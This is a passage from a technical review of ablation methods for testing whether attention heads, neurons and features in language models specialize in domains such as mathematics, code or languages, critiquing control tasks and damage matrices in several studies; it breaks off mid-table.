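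The heads the search returns also vary. With 100 runs, it found on average a third of the top five heads identified by removing heads one at a time, and with 300 runs it found 53%. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the effect, while the other three have small effects that are hard to rank. The search also saves less computation than it first appears to, because they try several group sizes and numbers of runs and keep the setting that produces the largest drop on the target. Running their full recommended grid of nine settings takes 1,800 evaluations.

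### Five heads per ability

Bair and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to search for mathematics heads, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, to search for code heads. Their control score is the average score on four benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages, ARC Challenge contains science questions, and MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects.

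The table shows the damage from removing the top five heads for each ability, in percentage points, averaged over three runs of the search.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K damage | Control damage | MBPP, intact | MBPP damage | Control damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 1.0 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 1.3 | 46.2 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 1.0 | 58.4 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
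| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 0.7 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 2.2 |

A single head can account for much of the effect. In one run on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top mathematics head alone lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1 points and did not change the control scores. Removing all five heads lowered the GSM8K score by 48.4 points and the control scores by 1.1 points.

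Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize their abilities more strongly, because removing five heads lowers their accuracy by more points. This conclusion depends on measuring the loss in points rather than as a share of the intact model's accuracy. On GSM8K, the share lost falls as model size increases in the Llama models, from 69% to 62% to 52%. In the Qwen models, the middle size loses the largest share.

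The search ranked heads only by damage to the target, not to the controls. Bair and colleagues therefore take the low control damage as a sign that specialization arises naturally in these models. But they also filtered out the universal heads, whose removal would have raised the control damage. Without this filter, L1H29 in Llama 3.1 8B (head 29 in layer 1, counting both from zero) would rank above every head on the final list. Removing this universal head also crippled performance on code and the general benchmarks.

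The filter removed only three of the model's 1,024 heads, so the low damage to the control tasks is still informative. Among the remaining 1,021, the heads that mattered most for GSM8K had little effect on the controls. But the filter may have missed some universal heads. These are typically in the first two layers, as are four of the five mathematics heads listed for Qwen 2.5 7B. One of those four, L0H25, is also on Qwen's list of rhyming heads.

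### Small errors in long answers

The targets and controls also differ in how the model must answer. *Your first task*, part of the manual for the widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness, gives example set-ups in which the model generates text for GSM8K but only chooses between "no" and "yes" for BoolQ. A solution to a word problem can run to hundreds of tokens, and one wrong number early on can make the rest wrong.

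If an answer is right only when each of its n tokens is right, and each token has probability p of being right, then

P(correct answer) = pⁿ

| Probability per token | 1 token | 3 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 81.9% |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 36.7% |
| 99% | 99% | 97.0% | 13.4% |

An ablation that makes the model wrong on one token in a hundred, whatever the subject, would barely change a multiple-choice score but would ruin a long calculation. The formula overstates the problem, since many tokens in a solution can change without affecting the result, and a model can correct some of its errors. But even 20 critical steps considerably amplify a small loss of accuracy.

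Small per-token errors that compound over a long answer could explain the whole GSM8K result for Llama 3.1 8B. The model keeps 48% of its intact accuracy after the ablation. Over 200 tokens, the probability of getting each token right would only have to fall by about 0.4% to cause this, which is too small a drop to show up on the control tasks.

However, removing the same five heads also lowered the model's score by 60.2 points on Arithmetic, a separate set of bare calculations. EleutherAI's *GPT-3 Arithmetic Test Dataset* contains ten groups of problems, such as two-digit multiplication and five-digit addition, and pairs each question with one correct completion. No answer has more than six digits. If answers were three tokens long, a 0.4% fall in each token's chance of being right would lower the Arithmetic score by about one point. A 60.2-point drop from 85.3% would require that chance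 to fall by about a third.

Bair and colleagues list Arithmetic among their multiple-choice sets, although its items have no answer options. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, an item with a single completion counts as correct only if the model would produce that completion by taking the most probable token at every step. The model therefore has to produce the answer itself, as in GSM8K, but the answer is short.

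Two other results support a role in arithmetic. Removing the heads that the search found using Arithmetic, which has no long answers, lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points and the control scores by only 0.2. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points on average but did not lower the Arithmetic score.

This reply applies to only some of the models. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the GSM8K heads lowered Arithmetic accuracy from 68.3% to 14.7%. But in Llama 3.2 1B, Arithmetic accuracy fell only from 51.7% to 49.7%, although the model lost more than two thirds of its GSM8K accuracy. Compounding alone predicts a loss of about one point on Arithmetic there, so the result is consistent with heads that help with long answers in general. The heads might also help the model understand word problems. The five heads that the search found using Arithmetic in this model don't overlap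 with its five GSM8K heads. Bair and colleagues report no Arithmetic scores for the Qwen models, which include the one with the 60.5-point drop.

Generated answers can also be marked wrong because of their format. In ChuckMcSneed's *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a thread about a low mathematics score, staff of the Open LLM Leaderboard explain that the grader rejects correct answers that lack an expected closing phrase. Something similar may explain why the intact Qwen 2.5 14B scores 45.8% on GSM8K while the 7B model scores 82.6%. If a head helps a model keep to a required format, removing it can look like a loss of mathematical ability. Code is at least as vulnerable to formatting errors, since one misplaced bracket can make an otherwise correct program fail.

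Separating the effects of subject and format requires testing both subjects in each format. The table shows the damage from removing the GSM8K heads in Llama 3.1 8B. A dash means that Bair and colleagues' results by task don't include a score.

| | Long generated answer | Short answer, no options | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 (GSM8K) | 60.2 (Arithmetic) | – |
| Other subjects | – | – | 1.0 (four benchmarks) |

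Both mathematics scores come from open-ended tests, and all the control scores come from multiple-choice tests. The large differences between the rows could therefore still reflect the difference between producing an answer and recognizing one. MBPP would add an open-ended control task, and the mathematics questions in MMLU would add a multiple-choice mathematics test.

### A question format that looks like a domain

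When Bair and colleagues applied their search to WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, they found a case in which an effect of format looked like an effect of subject matter. In the two smaller Llama models, after they filtered out the universal heads, the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity sections all depended on the same one or two heads. The table shows the effect of removing one of these, L0H14, from Llama 3.2 3B.

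| Benchmark | Intact accuracy (%) | Accuracy without L0H14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.5 | 23.4 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1 | 24.8 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7 | 25.6 |
| MMLU | 60.4 | 23.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| BoolQ | 78.4 | 73.0 |
| GSM8K | 65.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, so the model fell to chance on WMDP and MMLU. If an experimenter had used only the last four benchmarks as controls, L0H14 would have looked like a head for dangerous biology, because removing it lowered the biology score by 41.1 points and the control scores by an average of only 2.0. Adding MMLU as a control shows that removing the head also lowered the score by 36.7 points on a test of mostly harmless subjects.

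L0H14 may help the model connect an answer to its letter. In their standard versions, MMLU and WMDP label the options with letters and compare the probabilities of the letters, while ARC compares the probabilities of the words in each answer. This narrower explanation fits better than Bair and colleagues' description of these as "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads, because ARC Challenge also tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and its score did not fall.

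If L0H14 only handles lettered options, ablating it does not remove the hazardous biology knowledge from the model, and that knowledge may still appear in answers to ordinary questions. Repeating the WMDP questions without letters would test this directly.

The same head shows how an unusual control can distort an average. Bair and colleagues report that removing L0H14 improved the nine tasks outside the affected group by 3.5 points on average. The entire gain came from one task, in which the number of swear words rose by 39.8%. The other eight fell by an average of 1.0 points.

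Swearing also needs a format-matched control when it is the target. Bair and colleagues measured it by counting the swear words in answers to 12 prompts, most of which ask for a list or examples. Removing one head, L11H2, from Llama 3.1 8B reduced the count by 82%. The head might promote swear words, but removing it might also have made the model refuse more often or write shorter lists. Multiple-choice benchmarks would not detect either change, but requests for other mildly offensive material would check for refusals, and requests for lists of birds would check for shorter lists.

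### Changing only the question

One way to match the format is to keep nearly the whole prompt and change only the question. Mazaheri (2026) did this in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, a study of how Qwen3.6-27B makes information available for its answers. Each prompt contained a short table pairing four languages with letters, followed by a three-sentence passage. One version asked which language the passage was in, and another asked for the letter paired with that language. The control version asked whether the passage contained a question mark, which the model can answer without identifying the language. All three versions ended with the same cue, "Answer:".

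Mazaheri then intervened on the residual stream after layer 39 of 64, at the last 12 tokens of the prompt. This removes much more than ablating one head does, because the stream carries everything the earlier layers computed at those positions. In the main test, Mazaheri replaced the stream at those positions with its average over other prompts that asked the same question. The table gives the damage in percentage points on 50 prompts per version, and negative numbers are improvements.

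| Intervention | Name the language | Give its letter | Question mark (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream replaced by its average | 60 | 12 | −8 |
| MLP output of layer 39 set to zero | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Stream set to zero | 44 | 64 | 50 |

Replacing the stream with its average lowered accuracy at naming the language from 98% to 38% but raised the control score from 92% to 100%. An unchanged or improved control score could mean that the test was too easy to show damage. Mazaheri checked this by setting the output of the layer's MLP block to zero. This lowered the control score by 22 points, which showed that it could fall, and did not lower the score on either of the other versions.

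This check shows that some interventions can lower the control score, but the control could still miss other damage. Most passages in ordinary nonfiction contain no question mark, so the correct control answer was probably "no" for most prompts. If so, the average stream would also favor "no", and inserting it could correct the model's few wrong answers even while erasing the model's information about the passage. The perfect score after the intervention fits this explanation. On a control with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, accuracy would fall to about 50% if the intervention erased that information.

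The amount of damage also depends on the question and the intervention. The drop was five times as large when the model had to name the language as when it had to give its letter, although both tasks require the model to identify the language. When Mazaheri set the stream to zero instead, all three versions lost at least 44 points and the contrast with the control mostly disappeared. Replacing only the attention output of layer 39 with its average changed no version's score by more than 2 points, so the 60-point drop isn't enough to identify a specialized component within that layer.

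### Difficulty, vocabulary and token frequency

Even tasks with the same format can differ in how far their scores can fall. Llama 3.1 8B has similar scores on GSM8K (78.5%) and the four controls (71.7% on average). But guessing gives 50% on BoolQ and about 25% on the other three controls, so the average control score can fall by only about 40 points before it reaches chance, while the GSM8K score can fall by the full 78.5.

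Dividing each drop by the available range gives

GSM8K: 40.6 / 78.5 = 52%

controls: 1.0 / 40.4 = 2.5%

The mathematics heads still look highly selective, but the ratio of target to control damage falls from 41 to 21. Mazaheri applies a similar correction. On a larger sample of 200 passages, the model scored 94% on both the letter question, which has four possible answers, and the question-mark control, which has two. Rescaled so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, these scores become 92% and 88%, so the two versions remain closely matched.

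A large difference in accuracy between the target and control tasks can make a comparison useless. When Mazaheri repeated the study on a smaller model, the model answered 42.0% of the letter questions and 98.5% of the control questions correctly. The study's main measure reflects how prominently the language's name appears in the model's internal vectors. The gap in this measure between the letter and control questions was nearly three times as large as in the original model. Mazaheri rejected the comparison because the letter questions' greater difficulty could have caused the gap.

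Answer length matters in multiple-choice controls too. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains that the standard accuracy score adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, which favors short options. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats. A 20-token option loses 2.0 nats and a 5-token option loses 0.5, which shifts the comparison by 1.5 nats toward the shorter option. If correct options tend to be longer in one set than in the other, accuracy will fall more on that set even though the harm per token is the same.

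The control task's vocabulary has to match too. A control for mathematics should include numbers that the model has to read but not combine, such as dates or prices in a passage, to rule out heads that only read numbers. Smaller mismatches can also matter. In Mazaheri's matched design, every version of the prompt contained the table with the language's name. Printing the name in only some versions inflated the main effect, again measured on internal vectors, by 26%.

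The frequency of the answer tokens can create a difference as well. A damaged model may rely more on how common each token is in general. Suppose that after an ablation, a tenth of each prediction comes from these overall frequencies:

new probability = 0.9 × old probability + 0.1 × overall frequency

If two correct answers both start at a probability of 1%, and one is a common word that makes up 5% of all text while the other is very rare, the ablation raises the common word to 1.4%, a gain of 0.34 nats, and lowers the rare word to 0.9%, a loss of 0.11 nats. A target set full of technical terms would then look more damaged than a control set of everyday words, although the ablation affected both in the same way. Researchers should therefore match answers on how common they are as well as on the intact model's probabilities.

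Matching a control task too closely to the target task can turn it into another mathematics task, so what to match depends on the claim. Controls should require reading numbers if the claim is that a head performs arithmetic, but not if the claim is only that the head matters for numerical text, because reading numbers is then part of the target.

### Why one control is not enough

No single task can match the target in every respect and still belong to another domain. Several controls can divide the work, with each sharing a different feature of the target. For the mathematics heads, a set of controls might look like this:

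| Other possible role of the heads | Control task that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Keeping any long answer on track | Writing code or a long explanation without calculations |
| Reading numbers | Copying a price or date from a passage |
| Finding two items in the prompt and combining them | Joining a first name and a surname given separately |
| Producing an exact answer without options | Completing a factual sentence |

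If removing the heads hurts performance on mathematics but not on any of the four controls, none of the roles those controls test can easily explain the result alone. If performance on one control also falls, the heads may be serving the role that control tests.

Relying on one control task can be misleading, as the universal heads show. Removing L1H31 from Llama 3.1 8B lowers GSM8K by 77.2 points and Arithmetic by 85.3, to zero, but lowers MMLU by only 0.2. A researcher who used MMLU as the sole control would report that the head is almost perfectly selective for mathematics. But the same removal lowers HellaSwag by 47.8 points, ARC Challenge by 32.8 and BoolQ by 22.3. WMDP is also almost unchanged, so the model can apparently still choose among lettered options when it can do little else. By contrast, using MMLU as a control does reveal that L0H14 in the smaller model is a format head.

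Averaging the controls can again hide this kind of damage. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the code heads lowered the average control score by 3.7 points but lowered HellaSwag by 9.1. Removing the rhyming heads lowered the average by 3.6 points and HellaSwag by 9.9. MMLU fell by no more than 1.3 points in either case. Reporting each control separately, or subtracting the largest control drop instead of the average, shows these side effects.

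Researchers who study several abilities already have extra controls, because they can test each ability's heads on the others. Code and rhyming are useful controls for mathematics because both require the model to generate an answer. If removing the mathematics heads did not reduce coding performance, those heads would be much less likely to have a general role in producing long answers.

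## Removing each domain's components and testing every domain

Removing each domain's components in turn and testing the model on every domain produces a damage matrix, with a row for each domain whose components were removed and a column for each domain tested. Three 2026 studies built such matrices for language models and reached conflicting conclusions about whether the models contain specialized parts.

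### Reading a damage matrix

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, searched Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for groups of learned features that become active together. Some groups corresponded to facts about countries, others to translating words and others to transforming verbs, for example into the past tense. The intact model answered every question correctly. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they removed the groups.

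| Features removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Word translation | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Verb transformation | 27 | 36 | 37 |

The diagonal shows the damage to each set's own domain. If every domain had its own components, the diagonal would be large and the other cells close to zero. A row of large values suggests components that are important across domains, like the verb features here, and a column of large values a fragile task. In this study, the diagonal excludes questions about the exact item whose features were removed. The zero for country facts therefore means that removing the features for one country's capital did not affect questions about other facts.

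In the second row, the translation features look specialized because removing them hurts only translation. But the second column shows that removing the verb features hurts translation more. No two rows form a double dissociation, because in every pair one removal does at least as much damage as the other on all three tasks. A single shared resource could therefore explain the whole table. The verb sets may also be larger, because Deng and colleagues kept only features that recurred across prompts for the other two tasks but did not do this for verbs.

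One way to separate the three patterns is to subtract the row and column averages from each cell:

remainder = cell − row average − column average + overall average

The verb cell on the diagonal shrinks from 37 to 5.1 because removing the verb features causes most of that damage in every domain. The translation cell also comes to 5.1. The country cell comes to 2.4 even though its damage was zero, because its row and column averages are both low. The remainder, like any difference between tasks, depends on the scale used to measure damage.

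An experimenter can also build a matrix by keeping components instead of removing them. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) keeps the connections in one task's circuit, overwrites all the others with values from an altered input, and measures how well the model performs a second task. This tests whether one task's circuit is sufficient for another. A full matrix takes about 20 hours per model on one GPU, because the number of tests grows with the square of the number of tasks.

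### Whole blocks and single neurons

Li and Subramani tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification, questions about the colors of objects, and the easy and hard versions of the ARC science questions.

They used gradients to estimate each component's importance. Every question has an altered version with a different answer, and a component's score is

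score = (activity on altered input − activity on original input) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the correct answer changes with the component's activity. The product estimates how much that log-probability would change if the component behaved as it does on the altered input. Because a single gradient can be close to zero even for an important component, EAP-IG, one of the two methods, averages the gradient over five steps between the two inputs. The other method, RelP, changes the rules for computing the gradient.

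For each question they took the top 10% of components, and they built a task's circuit from the components that appeared for at least half of its questions. They then set each circuit to zero and tested all six tasks. The specificity gap for task A is

gap = damage to A from removing A's circuit − average damage to A from removing each other task's circuit

The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over tasks and models.

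| Components in the circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

A task depends only slightly more on its own circuit than on other tasks' circuits when the circuits are made of heads and blocks, but much more when they are made of neurons.

The gap compares the effects of different ablations on the same task, within one column of the matrix, so a task's general fragility does not by itself produce a gap. Whether one circuit damages a task more than another also does not depend on the task's scale. This protection applies to individual comparisons within a column, but not to the averages in the table. Averaged over all tasks, the gap equals the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells, which is the same result as comparing tasks along the rows. Tasks whose accuracy can fall further therefore count for more.

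Comparing ablations also requires removing sets of similar size, but the neuron circuits vary widely in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for hard ARC questions has about 170 neurons, the one for addition about 850 and the one for object colors about 6,900. The large gap for object colors could partly reflect its circuit's size. Size is less likely to explain the ARC result, because removing ARC's very small circuit still damaged ARC more than removing the other circuits did on average.

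### Why the larger circuits show no gap

Removing a circuit made of attention heads and MLP blocks takes out so much of the model that little performance remains to compare. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which contain about 221,000 neurons, 260 times as many as addition's neuron circuit. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect-object identification are identical, so no test could distinguish them.

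Accuracy can also fall to its floor whichever circuit the experimenter removes, and then similar drops don't show that the circuits are equally important. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, removing addition's own circuit from Llama 3.2 3B lowered addition accuracy by 99 points, and removing another task's circuit lowered it by 99 points on average. On hard ARC questions, the drops were 41 and 40 points, which took accuracy from about 69% to near the 25% the model would get by guessing.

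When Li and Subramani limited each circuit to the top 1% of components, however, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. In Gemma 2 2B, this circuit has only two MLP blocks. A block can therefore matter more for one task than for others, but removing nearly all the blocks hides this difference.

To find out where the damage comes from, they split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the parts that belong to only one circuit. Removing the shared core caused the largest drop in performance on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to a task's circuit usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was again the exception, because removing its exclusive components hurt addition far more than it hurt the other tasks.

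This may be partly because addition's circuit contains more MLP blocks than the others. In Llama 3.2 3B, it includes all 28, while the other circuits include roughly 16 to 21. The components exclusive to addition therefore include several whole MLP blocks, while those exclusive to other tasks are mostly attention heads.

Seventeen components of Llama 3.2 3B, fourteen MLP blocks and three heads, belong to all six circuits. One head gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which contains no information about the task. Another gives 74% to the body of the prompt and attends to the task's content, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in a sentence. This head contributes to many tasks in a similar way, so a component can be important to all six tasks and still have a clear function.

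### Specific neurons that rarely recur

Neuron circuits have a different weakness. Few of the neurons important for one question are important for the next. In Gemma 2 2B, the task circuit contains only 9.4% of the neurons selected for a single question, on average. For heads and blocks, the figure is at least 91% on every task. A neuron circuit may therefore be specific to a task without describing most of what the model does on any one example.

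Such a circuit can miss components that a task depends on. In indirect-object identification, removing the neuron circuit did not lower accuracy. Li and Subramani found the same with learned features in Gemma 2 2B, where removing the 256 features shared across examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing the features selected for each example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary with the example.

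Boolean logic also had no gap in Gemma 2 2B, because the intact model was already close to chance on the task and removing components could not lower its accuracy much. The average neuron gap in this model is 29.7% of intact accuracy. Two of the six tasks contribute almost nothing to that figure, so the average for the other four is about 45%.

Learned features gave an average gap of 28.3%, nearly the same as neurons, with about a tenth as many units. This suggests that the advantage of small components is not specific to neurons. Li and Subramani did not test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks that require long answers.

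### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They grouped the tasks into four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) based on which brain network people would be expected to use for each task. For each task, they ranked neurons with a gradient method similar to Li and Subramani's, using only the activity just before the answer, and took the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons.

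While the model worked on a question, they replaced these neurons' activity with what it would have been on an altered version with a different answer, rather than setting it to zero. In an addition problem, for example, the altered version might change 86 + 15 to 86 + 16. Replacing the activity this way removes the original information and also pushes the model toward a particular wrong answer.

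Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. These averages exclude the diagonal, which is the damage to the task used to choose the neurons. This makes the test more demanding than Li and Subramani's, in which a circuit only has to matter for the task used to select it. It is also better evidence for a domain, because neurons that mattered for only one task would not raise the average within-domain drop.

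The table gives the average drops in percentage points. The third column follows the rows of the matrix, and the fourth follows the columns.

| Domain | Its neurons, its other tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

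The evidence for social reasoning is much weaker than for the other domains. Removing its own neurons damaged social reasoning only about twice as much as removing other domains' neurons did, and neither comparison for this domain was statistically significant.

The overall figure of 25.9 points also depends heavily on formal reasoning, because that domain has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across them, which is still a large contrast of about eight to one.

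Some tasks within a domain are also very similar. Formal reasoning includes nine arithmetic tasks, and addition and subtraction each appear twice, once in digits and once in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same format, two worked examples followed by a new case. If removing the neurons for one of these seven tasks also impairs the others, the tasks could share neurons for physical reasoning or for that format. Comparing them with the two physical tasks in other formats would help distinguish these explanations.

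### The GPT-2 and word-meaning controls

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, so neurons that respond to vocabulary could produce a similar pattern. Han and colleagues tested this by measuring the overlap between the top neurons for each pair of tasks. They divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

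In one control, they repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which can represent the meanings of many words but cannot do most of the reasoning tasks. They counted an item as correct only if the model preferred the right answer on both the original and the altered version, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. GPT-2 got 77% on language but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6.

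This is evidence that similar vocabulary alone does not produce the full pattern. But the comparison is less informative because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer on both versions of a reasoning question, which left the attribution method little difference to trace. The top 0.1% of its neurons is also only about 37 neurons, so overlaps are noisier. A model of intermediate ability, or one of the large models partway through training, would be a closer comparison.

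In the other control, they grouped the tasks by how similar the prompts were in wording and meaning, instead of by neuron overlap. They scored each grouping by its agreement with the four domains, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence meanings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
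| Word meanings (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Input vectors of Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 |

Neuron overlap also remained higher within domains when a regression adjusted for each kind of similarity. The effect of domain was 0.47 standard deviations after adjusting for word meanings, but only 0.14 after adjusting for sentence meanings. Similar meaning may therefore account for much of the overlap, though not all of it. Both controls concern overlap, so they support the damage results only indirectly.

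### Languages, code and academic subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, compared two kinds of domain in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One kind was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code; the other was quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They chose neurons by activity instead of attribution.

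For each neuron they averaged the absolute value of its activity over all tokens from a domain, then computed its activation share:

share for domain d = average activity on d / sum of average activities on all four domains

A neuron that is equally active on all four domains has a share of 0.25 for each. A neuron with an average activity of 0.6 on Chinese and 0.1 on each other domain has a Chinese share of 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. Armstrong and colleagues call a neuron strongly selective if its largest share exceeds 0.60. Like the LAPE score for language neurons, the share does not depend on how active a neuron is overall.

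They excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity across domains, because removing these tends to hurt performance in every domain. A neuron that is highly active in every domain has a share near 0.25, so ranking by share would rarely select it. The exclusion probably matters more for the random control, where removing a few such neurons could do a lot of damage.

For each domain, they set the 2% of neurons with the highest share to zero. Net damage is the damage this caused minus the damage from zeroing a random set of the same size. Removing the selected neurons can therefore do harm even when the net damage is zero, if removing random neurons does just as much.

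None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models was strongly selective for an academic subject. Between 0.65% and 1.14% were strongly selective for a language or for code. The damage matrices for these domains were nearly diagonal, meaning that removing one domain's neurons mostly damaged that domain. In Mistral 7B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats more than removing random neurons did, but the loss on English by only 0.013 nats more.

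The four sets together contain nearly 8% of each model's neurons, so at least 85% of the neurons in them fall below the threshold of 0.60. Removing them still causes this damage, so sets made mostly of moderately selective neurons can evidently be very important to a language. The absence of strongly selective neurons for academic subjects is therefore weak evidence against specialization, and the damage matrix is a more direct test.

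### A ratio of 595 to 1

Armstrong and colleagues summarize each matrix by dividing the average on the diagonal by the average off it. They report ratios up to 595 to 1 for languages and code. The table shows the averages in nats, with differences and ratios calculated from the rounded averages.

| Model | Diagonal | Off the diagonal | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 | 1.83 | −152 |
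| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.19 | −0.060 | 2.25 | −37 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.37 | 0.006 | 3.36 | 562 |

The figure of 595 presumably comes from the unrounded results for Mistral. That ratio's denominator is close to zero and depends on which random neurons were removed. The ratio would be about 211 if that random set had done 0.01 nats less damage to every domain, and about −840 if it had done 0.01 nats more. The difference would be 3.36 in all three cases, because the same random damage is part of both averages and cancels. The difference is large in every model, which supports the finding without the ratio.

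The small or negative values off the diagonal partly follow from the selection method. A neuron with a high Chinese share is relatively inactive on English text, so setting it to zero there changes little. Random neurons tend to be more active on English, so removing them can do more harm. The selection method does not guarantee the large values on the diagonal, so this explanation does not undermine them.

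Armstrong and colleagues note that the neuron sets for different languages overlap by at most 0.3%. The way shares are defined weakens this as evidence of specialization, because a neuron's four shares add up to 1 and a high share for one domain leaves less for the others. The sets for academic subjects also overlap very little, by at most 1.6%, and Armstrong and colleagues do not regard those sets as specialized.

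### Are the subject matrices flat?

In the damage matrices for academic subjects, the three models' average net damage was 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points on the diagonal and 3.1 to 7.6 points off it, although Armstrong and colleagues describe these matrices as flat. They put the highest ratio of diagonal to off-diagonal damage at 2.4, which would pass the threshold of 2 that Mechanistic Validity suggests. But their ranges imply that the highest ratio is at least 3.9, because the model with the off-diagonal average of 3.1 has a diagonal average of at least 12.1.

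Removing a subject's neurons hurt that subject more than the others on average, but removing the elementary science neurons hurt all four subjects, so it is fairer to call these matrices weakly diagonal. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the science neurons' broad effect to general vocabulary and common sense that the science questions share with the other tests.

Armstrong and colleagues also used different measures for the two kinds of domain. They scored languages and code by average loss on running text, which can rise by many nats, and subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which can fall only to the level of guessing. Because the measures differ, a ratio of 595 for one and 2.4 for the other cannot show how much more specialized the language neurons are. Reporting the log-probability of correct answers to the subject questions would make the results easier to compare.

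They also tested the model on the GSM8K word problems after removing each language's neurons. This adds a column for a task with no neuron set of its own. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the random removal, in percentage points.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
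| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

The word problems are in English, but they depend more on the code neurons than on the English ones. The test had only 150 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, but removing the code neurons has a large effect in all three models. This effect fits Han and colleagues' finding that mathematics and code tasks share many neurons. It also means that "code" may be too narrow a name for these neurons, since a matrix shows side effects only in the domains included as columns.

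### Where the studies conflict

Li and Subramani found little specialization in circuits of heads and blocks but a lot in circuits of neurons. Han and colleagues found specialized neurons for several kinds of reasoning, including physical and social reasoning, all tested mainly in English. This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that specialized neurons form only where the training text divides into distinct kinds of token, as it does for different languages.

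| Study | Parameters (billions) | Selection | Share of neurons removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani, blocks and heads | 2.6–4 | Attribution | Up to about 92% in Gemma 2 2B | Almost no gap |
| Li and Subramani, neurons | 2.6–4 | Attribution | About 1% in Gemma 2 2B | Gap of 27 to 29 points |
| Han and colleagues | 24–123 | Attribution | 0.1% | 25.9 points within domains, 2.5 across |
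| Armstrong and colleagues, languages and code | 1.5–7 | Activity | 2% | Strongly diagonal |
| Armstrong and colleagues, subjects | 1.5–7 | Activity | 2% | Weakly diagonal |

**Component size.** An MLP block contains thousands of neurons that can serve different tasks, so removing it is likely to affect many tasks. This probably explains part of the difference between Li and Subramani's two results. But they also removed far more of the model when they removed blocks, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of component size. Removing large components can also have selective effects, as Bair and colleagues found when they removed five whole attention heads.

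Removing more neurons tends to spread the damage to other domains. Han and colleagues varied the number of neurons they removed from Qwen2.5 32B. The results below are in percentage points.

| Neurons disrupted | Same domain | Other domains | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
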